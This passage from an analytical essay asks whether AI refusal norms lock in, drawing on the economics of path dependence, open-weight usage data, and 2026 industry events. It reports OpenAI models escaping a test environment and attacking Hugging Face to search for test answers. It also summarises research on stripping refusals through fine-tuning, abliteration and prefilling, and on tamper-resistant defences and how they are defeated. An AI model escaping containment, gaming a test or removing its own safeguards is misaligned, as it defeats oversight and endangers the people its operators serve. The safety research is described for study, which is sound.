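Neither model in this example is better overall. Arthur also considered a case in which everyone has the same tastes and one option is worse at the start but improves faster. Suppose the reserved model is worth 10 points plus 0.1 for each user, and the frank model is worth 4 points plus 0.3 for each user. The first writer compares 10 with 4 and chooses the reserved model, and so does everyone after her. But if both models had the same number of users, the frank one would be worth more with more than 30 users each.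 With 90 each, it would be worth 31 points and the reserved model 19. Every writer has chosen sensibly, but the later ones are worse off than if the early ones had chosen the frank model.

### Whether popularity attaches to the norm

In Arthur's model, lock-in requires that a technology become more valuable as more people use it and that their choices last. If extra users added nothing, each writer would choose the AI model she preferred and the market would split evenly. Arthur notes that two technologies can also share a market if the gains from popularity eventually run out.

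Open weights weaken both conditions. The novelist can delete a model and try another. More importantly, she can remove the rule she dislikes and keep the benefits of the model's popularity, because a modified copy of the reserved model runs in the same programs as the original and works with the same guides and add-ons. To her the copy would be worth 10 + 6.0 = 16.0 points, more than either of the models on offer, if getting it took no effort and the edit did no damage. This is the objection to the fear of lock-in, put in Arthur's terms, and it is a good one because his adopters had to take a technology whole.

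How far it succeeds depends on the effort of switching. She switches from the reserved model to a modified copy only if finding, checking and running the copy takes less than 2 points of effort. A writer who prefers frankness by only half a point would stay even if switching were four times as easy. So a small obstacle to switching can preserve a norm among people with mild objections, who may be the majority, while people with strong objections leave.

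The calculation also depends on the norm. If the novelist dislikes the regretful narrator, she is unlikely to find a ready-made copy that suits her, so Arthur's model needs far fewer qualifications.

### The typewriter dispute

The best-known historical example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made famous among economists. As Puffert recounts David's argument, the layout was partly meant to stop an early typewriter design from jamming, and that design soon went out of use. QWERTY won because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and people learning to type chose the layout that offices had. August Dvorak's rival layout, introduced in the 1930s, gained only a small following, although experiments seemed to show that it was much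 better.

Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined those experiments and found that most claims for the new layout came from Dvorak's own writings. They also found that Dvorak, as a lieutenant commander, had supervised a favourable US Navy study. They cite ergonomic studies that put the layout's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%, while the design expert Donald Norman estimated about 10%. On any of these figures, retraining typists probably wouldn't be worth the cost. Puffert accepts this but thinks a modest version of David's main point still holds, since history partly explains the keyboard people use today.

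*Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) found that the layout was about as good a solution to a serious but temporary problem as its designers could have managed in 1873. A rule against graphic violence might similarly be sensible while a company can't tell a novelist from a thirteen-year-old, and then remain after the company can reliably check ages.

But a refusal rule is much easier to leave behind than QWERTY. A typist who switches has to relearn a skill and then find the new layout on every machine she uses, while the novelist only has to type the same request into a modified model to get her scene. If economists can't agree that QWERTY is a costly case of lock-in, the case for calling refusals on open-weight models lock-in looks weaker still.

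### Are people who keep a default content with it?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis make a more general argument, which challenges the whole idea of lock-in by default. They point out that history can shape an outcome without doing any harm, as when someone parts his hair on the left all his life because of a whim. Sometimes history leaves people with an option they regret, but nobody could have known better when they chose it. Liebowitz and Margolis count an outcome as a real failure, which they call third-degree path dependence, only if a better one was known and people could have reached it at a cost lower than the benefit. If the cost of changing exceeds the benefit, staying put is the efficient choice.

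By this test, complaints about defaults become harder to justify as safety training becomes easier to remove. Suppose that frank writing models were much better for novelists and that anyone could download one. Novelists would switch, and somebody would make money by showing them how. Since most people haven't switched, they presumably don't care enough about the rule to bother. Some experimental evidence also supports this confidence in markets. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, describes laboratory experiments in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stuck with an inferior product and found none. However, experimenters can decide in advance which product is inferior, whereas people disagree about which norms are inferior, and someone who has only ever used one set may have no view.

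Research on pensions gives a reason to doubt that people who keep a default are content with it. In 1998 a large American company began to enrol new employees in its pension savings plan automatically, though they could opt out, whereas earlier recruits had to opt in. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) that 86% of employees hired under the new system took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before. Many of the new employees also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company picked for them, which few earlier recruits had chosen.

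Changing a pension election takes little effort compared with what is at stake. If each employee had taken the option she wanted, the company's default would hardly have mattered, but it did. So we can't infer that the novelist prefers a reserved model just because she keeps it, any more than we can infer that the earlier recruits didn't want pensions.

People don't feel the loss of an unclaimed pension from day to day, but a novelist whose model declines to write her chapter notices at once and may look for an alternative that evening. This difference helps the objection, because the default effect should be weaker for refusals than for norms that never interrupt anyone, such as a model's habit of giving a fictional detective balanced opinions on prison reform.

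### The costs that remain

The download may be free, but the novelist faces other obstacles. She first has to know that the refusal is a rule somebody chose, that modified models exist, and which of the dozen versions of a given model writes well. She also needs suitable hardware. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) track the leading open language models and find that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads, which suggests that most people use models that fit on modest machines. If her modified copy works badly, she has no company to call, and when the developer improves the original, she has to wait for a volunteer to modify the new version.

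For a business, legal exposure may matter more than any of these. A publisher's lawyers will want to know what the licence permits and who is responsible if the model defames somebody. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31% of 2025 Hugging Face downloads in its sample of the most popular models were of models with no documented licence. About 10% were of models whose licences include an acceptable-use policy. Another 55% were of models whose licences allow open use, so the licence alone is often no obstacle, and a novelist working alone may never read it.

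Some changes also require other people to change. Six writers on a television drama might share an assistant built into the software where they keep their scripts. One of them can run a modified model at home, but it won't have access to what the others wrote that morning, and the studio chooses the model for the shared assistant. Even if all six dislike one of the assistant's rules, each may find it easier to work around the rule than to organise a change.

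Britain's railways had a much larger version of this problem. They carried coal in small, outdated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, mostly because collieries and other private owners controlled the wagons. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until they replaced a large share of the wagons, and regulations obliged them to carry the old ones or compensate the owners. The old wagons were removed only after the government nationalised both coal and the railways. Another historian, Van Vleck, argued that small wagons suited British customers, and Liebowitz and Margolis found her case convincing. Puffert thinks Scott's evidence is stronger, and that the high cost of changing came from the institutions rather than the wagons.

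Liebowitz and Margolis would reply to such a list of costs that time spent searching and organising is a real cost, so a novelist who decides it isn't worth the trouble has made an efficient choice. That may be true, but they can then no longer claim that she is content. She would have preferred the other norm and has put up with this one because of the effort involved. The fear of lock-in is about norms that last for reasons like that, and MacAskill's later view of lock-in covers them.

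Thousands of writers would also each have to search for a modified model, even though the developer could relax the rule once for all of them. The developer has some reason to do that if enough customers complain, but people who don't know the rule is optional are unlikely to complain.

### Whose decisions become the defaults?

Defaults matter more when many people get them from the same source. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there. The organisation, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, warns that when developers release weights without training data or code, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream".

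The figure of 200 may be too low. Longpre and colleagues found that nearly half of downloads (49.6%) went to a group of 2,875 models. They formed this group from the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, and it is larger than 200 because different models reached the top in different weeks. If the Open Source Initiative's number comes from the same data, someone may have mistaken the weekly 200 for the total. Downloads are very concentrated on either count, since even 2,875 is a tiny share of the 1.88 million models on the site when Longpre and colleagues collected their data.

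However, many of these downloads have nothing to do with chatbots. The most downloaded models of all time include tools for classifying text and recognising images, which don't refuse anything, and automated software repeatedly downloads some old models without really using them. The total is therefore weak evidence of how many people use models that follow one company's idea of a safe answer.

Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that mainly repackage other developers' models, for instance by compressing them for home computers, received over 22% of downloads of models released in the most recent year. Most of these organisations pass on the norms of the models they repackage. A user may get the original developer's rules without ever dealing with that developer, because the repackager had no reason to change them.

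The researchers also credited downloads of adapted models to the developers of the models they were built on. By that measure, developers outside the top twenty increased their share from about 20% to more than half over several years, so upstream decisions were spreading among more developers. Much of the change came from people making image generators for particular artistic styles. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen gained share.

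Lambert and Brand looked only at language models and found that leadership changes quickly. They counted new derivatives, meaning fine-tuned and otherwise adapted models, and left out copies repackaged for home computers. European models, nearly all from Mistral, were the basis of 58% of new derivatives at their peak in January 2024 and 4% by February 2026. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. Over roughly the same two years, Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% to 69%.

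In Arthur's simplest model, a technology that has locked in a market never loses it. But the market for open models shifted towards one family and then another within about two years. The newer models were better or came in more convenient sizes, and switching was easy enough for people to adopt them. Lambert and Brand observe that users of open models tend to pick the best one available, so a small lead in performance can become a large lead in adoption. This is good evidence against long-lasting lock-in to any one company's model.

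It is weaker evidence about norms, because people who choose a model for its performance get its norms along with it. A programmer who moved from Llama to Qwen for better code also got a different company's answers about Tiananmen, probably without considering them. A norm on which the competing families differ may therefore change with the leading model, without anyone having rejected it, while a norm they share can survive every change of leader. The lean towards secular values that Zhang and colleagues found in nearly all the models they tested may be a shared norm of this kind. If Llama, Qwen and whatever replaces Qwen all stop the murder scene at the bedroom door, most novelists won't get the rest of the scene by switching models.

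## Does removal reach the closed models most people use?

Only people who have a model's weights can edit them, and nobody outside OpenAI can download ChatGPT's. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users. Many people use both, but either figure gives reason to doubt premise 3 of the objection, that open-weight models are capable and available enough to matter. If most people write, study and ask for advice with closed models, a norm could survive there no matter how many modified models other people download.

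### Who uses which models

Some widely quoted statistics suggest that open-weight models already have a large share of use. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, claimed when it announced its first report on open-source AI in July 2026 that open models "now power roughly a third of real-world AI usage". Other writers put the share at a fifth, or at more than half. Nearly all of these figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, which counts the tokens each model reads and writes.

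*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines prices and use on OpenRouter in mid-2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, follows the platform until November 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz) gives a later count. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* has comparable figures from Vercel, a cloud company for programmers.

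| Platform | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | about 20% | about 4% |
| OpenRouter | late 2025 | about a third | no figure |
| OpenRouter | mid-2026 | 69% | no figure |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |

Mozilla pairs a one-third share of usage with 4% of revenue, while the Open Source Initiative, citing the same report, pairs the 4% with a 20% share of usage. The second pairing is probably right because, according to *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026), the 4% and 20% figures both describe May to September 2025, while the one-third figure describes the end of that year.

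Prices support the same conclusion. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average. If open models did 20% of the work, they would earn 4% of the revenue (20 × 1 out of 20 × 1 + 80 × 6). If they did a third of the work, they would earn nearly 8%.

None of these figures describes "real-world AI usage" as a whole. Nagle and Yue put OpenRouter at just under 1% of the market for running language models. Nagle told MIT Sloan that the site attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, because it is built for switching between models. Vercel's share for June 2026 is less than half of OpenRouter's at about the same time, so the figures depend heavily on the platform.

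Counting tokens also gives more weight to work that uses many of them. If a coding agent uses a million tokens on one task and a chat uses two thousand, the coding task counts as much as five hundred chats. Shrivastava reports that the five models with the most tokens on OpenRouter in June 2026 were all open-weight, but that closed-model companies still led when Mozilla counted requests. Google had 28.7% of requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 20%. Open models were doing much of the coding and agent work, and closed models were doing most of the everyday chat.

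Some people run open-weight models without going through a marketplace, for example on the novelist's laptop or a bank's own servers. No one has a reliable figure for all AI use. But judging by the user counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, a large majority of people typing into a chat window are very likely using closed models.

### How far behind open models are

Open models' lack of ability explains less of this than one might expect. Shrivastava reports Mozilla's estimate that closed models led by 8 percentage points across the main benchmarks in January 2024 and by 0.5 that August. The lead was close to zero when DeepSeek released R1 early in 2025, then grew to 3.3 points as closed models improved at reasoning. Closed models are also better at carrying out long tasks as agents and at finding details in very long texts, which could help a novelist keep chapter thirty consistent with chapter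 two.

Benchmark points are hard to translate into usefulness, so others measure the gap in months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who put America's lead over China at six to nine months in June 2026. He was comparing countries, but China makes the best open-weight models. A few months later, the American government estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. Some people Axios spoke to doubted that benchmark gains showed China could compete at the frontier without more advanced chips.

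Customers have often stayed with closed models when a cheaper open one would have been good enough. Nagle concludes in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed models dominate, but "not necessarily because they're better". Support seems to be one reason. In Mozilla's survey of developers who add AI to their software, run by SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had put them into a finished product, compared with 63% of those using closed ones.

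So premise 3 is right about capability and, for programmers, largely right about availability. Whether open-weight models matter to the fear of lock-in depends on how much use has moved outside the norms that model developers set.

### How much use has left the developer's norms?

The share of all AI use that is no longer subject to the original developer's refusals is roughly *o* × *m*, where *o* is the share of all AI use that runs on open-weight models and *m* is the share of open-weight use that runs on modified models. Nobody has measured either number for AI use as a whole, so the table shows the results for different guesses.

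| Share of all use on open-weight models | If 1% of that is on modified models | If 5% is | If 20% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 70% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 14% |

The bottom row assumes the whole world resembles OpenRouter in mid-2026, which is far too generous. The middle row is close to Vercel's figure. The top row is probably the most accurate for chatbot conversations.

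The result is more sensitive to the second number, the share of open-weight use that is on modified models. From the middle of the table (1.5%), moving another ten points of all use to open-weight models raises the result to 2%, while moving another ten points of open-weight use to modified models raises it to 4.5%. Even in the bottom row, 71% of open-weight use would have to be on modified models before half of all use was free of the developers' refusals.

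Open-weight models' share of all use and the modified share of open-weight use may also move in opposite directions. Much of the recent growth in open-weight use seems to come from coding agents, and a business that wants cheaper code has little reason to look for a model without refusals. If open-weight use rose from 30% to 70% of all use while the modified share of it fell from 5% to 2%, modified models would go from 1.5% of all use to 1.4%. Open models could therefore overtake closed ones without any more people having escaped a norm.

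Even a small share of users can be a lot of people, since 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 12 million. A few million people using modified models would seriously test other definitions of safe behaviour, even if most AI use still followed one definition.

The calculation overstates how far removal frees people from a developer's norms, because a modified model keeps most of its developer's other norms. It also leaves out people who escape those norms by switching to a developer with different rules, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

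### Hugging Face changes models

Between July 9 and July 13, OpenAI models that had escaped from a restricted test environment attacked Hugging Face, which hosts most of the modified models described earlier. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the escaped models were searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test.

The security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruders had done. It first sent the log to closed models through their makers' commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and reports that they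 refused a large part, but not all, of the work.

The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis, which would usually take days, took hours, and none of the stolen passwords or attack data in the log had to leave the building.

This example supports the objection, because an organisation that urgently needed to escape a norm did so within days. But Hugging Face names Z.ai's own release as the model it used, so the case shows the value of having several developers with different rules. It would have tested the removal of safety training only if every capable model had refused. Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice, and few victims of an attack would have both. Nor did it want the norm abolished. It wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that it was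 passing its feedback to the companies concerned.

### Do closed developers relax their rules in response?

If customers can leave for a model with its safety training removed, a closed developer might refuse less to keep them. Removal would then affect even people who never use an open-weight model, and the small percentages in the table would understate its influence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both relaxed some rules in 2026, so we can examine their reasons.

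Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with limits on how far it would help people develop advanced language models, and users could not see when those limits applied. After complaints, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff," and the company made the limits visible but did not remove them.

Fable 5 also launched with nearly all biology questions blocked. A smaller AI system called a classifier checked each request and sent anything about biology to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and cut these diversions by about 85%, so that people could ask about things like their lab results. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) attributes the change to the number of harmless questions being blocked and doesn't mention open-weight models.

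The announcement most likely to be a response to open models came two weeks later, about a month after the Hugging Face disclosure. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic promised to reduce the blocks that approved security teams encountered. The timing suggests a connection, but Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had reported on June 9, a month before the attack, that Anthropic was working on a formal access programme. Anthropic says it first gave its strongest model to a few defenders so they could fix weaknesses before similar models became generally available. The expected spread of capable models, open or closed, therefore affected its timetable.

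In June, OpenAI made its own model for security specialists "more permissive". Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) presents this as part of a race to equip defenders and names Anthropic, another closed developer, as the rival.

There is good evidence that closed developers change their rules within weeks when customers complain, but no evidence that any of them did so because people were leaving for open-weight models, modified or not. This absence is only weak evidence that departures played no part, since a company has little reason to advertise that a free competitor forced it to change. Still, if complaints alone can change a rule, the rules of closed models are less fixed than the fear of lock-in suggests, for reasons unrelated to the removal of safety training.

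### Fable 5 disappears for nineteen days

The same model shows how quickly a closed model's norms can also tighten. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this amounted to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

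The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same weaknesses, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7 and closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

That reply implies that open models could influence closed ones. If anyone can download a model that does a task, a closed model prevents little harm by refusing it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes to build this reasoning into an industry standard for judging how serious a bypass is. A bypass would score low on one of the standard's four criteria if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, could already do what it unlocks. As open models improved, more bypasses would count as minor, and developers might eventually stop refusing some of the tasks they unlock.

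In this case the rule became stricter, even though the same capability was readily available elsewhere, including in a model that anyone could download. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

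Users of Fable 5 could do nothing about either change. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). People with a copy of Kimi K2.7 on their own machines could have kept using it, whatever companies or governments decided. The closed model's norms were locked in only in the sense that its customers could not change them, since others could.

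### Changing a closed model from outside

Developers of closed models have sometimes let customers fine-tune them for a fee. Qi and colleagues used such a service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on that work, lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that then offered fine-tuning or planned to. The brief warns that these services make closed models nearly as risky as open ones. Screening the training examples for harmful content isn't enough, because the researchers also weakened refusals with examples that content filters did not flag.

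A novelist could, in principle, train a private copy of a closed model on murder scenes from her published novels and make it less likely to refuse to write such scenes. But the copy would stay on the company's computers. The company could inspect her training examples, put a separate filter in front of the finished model, or delete it. She couldn't share it with other novelists as a volunteer can publish a modified open-weight model, and everyone else would still use the original.

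The effect on norms is therefore limited to each paying customer, and no evidence has emerged that a developer relaxed its general rules because of what customers did with fine-tuning. The company's control over who may change the weights protects a closed model's refusals.

### Exceptions for vetted customers

Companies can also make exceptions themselves through tiered access, keeping strict rules for the public and relaxing them for customers they have checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get fewer refusals when they study malicious software or test a repair. A smaller group of specialists gets a version trained mainly to be more permissive, with closer checks on who they are and what they do.

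Since October 6, 2026, Anthropic has had three access tiers of its own beyond what the public gets. The lowest covers incident response, the kind of work Hugging Face was doing, and is open to individuals who show a government identity document. The middle tier is for organisations that test systems with authorised attacks, and allows up to 75 users. The highest allows up to 25, and Anthropic reviews applications for it together with the US government. In its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

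Even the lowest tier would not have fully solved Hugging Face's problem. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days, which is a long time during a four-day attack. It also normally requires members to let it retain their data, whereas Hugging Face was glad to keep the attackers' data under its own control. Vetting doesn't guarantee access either. The trusted partners using Mythos 5 lost it in June along with everyone else, and some American organisations got it back only after the government approved them.

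Tiered access is sensible because a model can't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It also weakens the pressure that open models might put on closed ones. The customers with the best reasons to reject a rule, and the money and expertise to leave, can now get an exemption, which gives them less reason to campaign to change the rule. In June, Axios described organisations that had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them use its restricted model.

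These schemes cover security work, so the novelist can't join one. If a company set up a similar scheme for fiction, it would have to decide who counts as a novelist. Someone with a publisher and a contract could probably prove she qualifies and get the stabbing scene, but a nineteen-year-old writing her first book might not, and she would keep getting a version that leaves the stabbing out.

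## Could tamper-resistant safeguards make norms permanent again?

The nineteen-year-old could instead download an open-weight model whose refusals somebody else has removed. She has that option only because refusals are easy to remove, and premise 2 of the objection depends on this staying true. Several research teams are trying to make removal hard, mainly so that people can't use downloaded models to help build weapons. If they succeed, a developer's rules could remain in an open-weight model on every computer that runs it.

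These teams usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the training algorithm processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. A handful of steps can remove ordinary refusals, so a safeguard that survived thousands would be a big improvement. But Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Rehearsing the attack

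*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer starts with a model that has a safeguard, makes a temporary copy, and fine-tunes the copy to remove the safeguard, as an attacker would. The developer then adjusts the original so that a copy would be safer after the same fine-tuning, and repeats this process hundreds of times.

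One optimisation therefore sits inside another. Let θ stand for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights an attacker ends up with after starting from θ and training for a limited number of steps. Inside, the simulated attacker looks for an A(θ) that misbehaves. Outside, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ × (average of L_safety at A(θ), over many simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (L_ability at θ)

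L_safety measures how dangerous the model is after an attack, and L_ability measures how much worse the unattacked model has become at ordinary tasks. The developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂ according to how much each matters. Suppose model A scores 2 on L_safety and 1 on L_ability, while model B scores 1 and 1.5. With λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1, the totals are 9 for A and 5.5 for B, so training favours B, which is safer but less able. With λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ still 1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.6, so training favours A.

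Calculating exactly how each small change to θ would alter a whole attack is impractical, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It calculates what adjustment would make the shifted model safer, then applies that adjustment to the original model.

Tamirisa and colleagues built one version to suppress dangerous knowledge in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons, where guessing would score 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the protected model averaged 35.2%, while with the best older method they tested, the score returned to 61.3%. The protection also lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

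The version meant to protect refusals, which matters more to a novelist, was much less effective. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary safety training.

### What happened when others tested it

The TAR paper originally claimed that its knowledge safeguard could withstand up to 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of the original attacks on the published model with the original code, five times each, changing only the random seed. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely, but all three brought accuracy on the biology questions back above 60% in their best runs. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

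Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked largely by making the first few steps of an attack unstable, so that the weights changed too abruptly and the model broke. Once they avoided that instability, the weapons knowledge came back reliably. It also came back when they trained the model only on material that the safeguard wasn't meant to affect. Since that material shouldn't have taught the model anything about weapons, the knowledge had probably been in the weights all along.

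The safeguard had side effects that the original tests had missed. The protected model often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests, perhaps because the new training had overwritten some of its old refusals. Yet someone determined to remove the safeguard needed only a few more attempts.

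Averaging across attacks made TAR look stronger than it was. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that one type of fine-tuning largely defeated it, but that type accounted for only two of the 28 attacks in the average. People who remove refusals need only one method that works, so the strength of the objection to the fear of lock-in depends on how well a safeguard withstands the most successful attack.

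Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of the same Llama model with added defences, including TAR. For every pairing of model and method, they tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. They graded answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied with a harmful request and were specific and convincing. Every model's worst result was above 0.74, including the five with added defences.

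That figure is the worst result from 360 attempts on each model (9 × 40), so it doesn't measure how much searching a successful attack takes. But a small team could run a search on models of this size.

### Newer defences

Defences against fine-tuning can also leave models open to other attacks. TAR and a newer method, SEAM, are both designed to withstand fine-tuning, and SEAM does this by ensuring that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's general abilities. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used two attacks that involve no fine-tuning. One was abliteration, which exploits the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found, and the other makes a model begin its answer as if it had already agreed. On one set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Llama protected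 by SEAM from 2% to 73%. The rate rose from 5% to 26% with TAR, and from 13% to 85% with no added defence.

These figures overstate what a single modified model would do. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 different edits and counted a request as successful if any of them produced a harmful answer, whereas the novelist would download one edited model. When they picked the single most promising edit in advance, 58% of requests still succeeded against SEAM, but only 6% did against TAR, barely above the rate with no edit. TAR did worse on their two other sets of requests. An extra layer of training they designed against abliteration lowered success rates by 10% to 20%.

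*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) also argues that testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning is not enough, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes.

The most encouraging recent result for refusals comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Its method, PATCHER, simulates attacks during training as TAR does, but each attack lasts for hundreds of steps. That would normally take too much compute, because TAR simulates new attacks for every adjustment to the model. PATCHER records the shift in the weights from one long attack and reuses it for up to a thousand adjustments. Even so, training took about twice as long as plain safety fine-tuning, or about one and a half times as long when the two stages ran in parallel on separate chips.

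The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After harmful fine-tuning, the version with plain safety training answered 56.0% of one set of harmful requests, while the version with PATCHER answered 18.2%. On two other sets, PATCHER lowered the rate from 38.8% to 18.1% and from 58.6% to 26.5%.

The protection was weaker when the attack used a kind of data that the defence hadn't rehearsed. In the worst of those cases the rate fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. It also weakened as the attacker used more data. The mathematical analysis behind PATCHER suggests one reason why long attacks are hard to defend against. If the developer rehearses S steps and the real attacker takes T, where T is at least S, the error in the developer's training signal is at most roughly

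η × [a × T + b × (T − S)]

Here η is the size of each step, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. Longer rehearsals shrink the part of the bound that depends on the gap between S and T, but a × T remains even when the rehearsal is as long as the attack. If a and b are equal and the developer rehearses 300 steps, an attacker who takes 3,000 steps instead of 300 raises the bound from 300aη to 5,700aη, which is nineteen times as high. Because this is an upper bound, protection may fall more slowly. But the attacker picks T after the developer has fixed S, and can pick it again if the first attempt fails. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) finds that the six defences it tests erode as fine-tuning continues.

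The two most recent sets of tests also disagree about TAR. It held up better than SEAM in Kuo and colleagues' experiments, but did much worse than plain safety fine-tuning in PATCHER's, answering 91.2% of the requests compared with 56.0% for plain fine-tuning. Each team trained its own version of TAR and used different attacks, so neither ranking is conclusive. PATCHER's own figures come from its designers. According to Casper and colleagues, defences whose designers report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples have generally lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them.

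AI may also reduce the skill needed to remove a tamper-resistant safeguard. The EA Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once a model can help with the engineering, tamper resistance mostly increases the resources an attacker needs.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these methods try to control a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning it in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full set of text and others on the same set without documents that seemed to concern dangerous biology. A list of suspicious terms flagged about 8% of the documents. The strictest filter removed all of them, while a gentler one used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones late in training. Filtering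 took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and were about as good as the unfiltered one at unrelated tasks. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about those subjects, over ten times what defences added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid the older defence used for comparison.

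O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot in absolute terms, and they put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training text. The research dataset that supplied their test questions and attack text cost over $200,000 to make, and it was a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. Text that teaches the real thing would probably be harder to get.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, and did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Adding another defence prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. The experiments also used small models that had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. Filtering may not work for every developer, either. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

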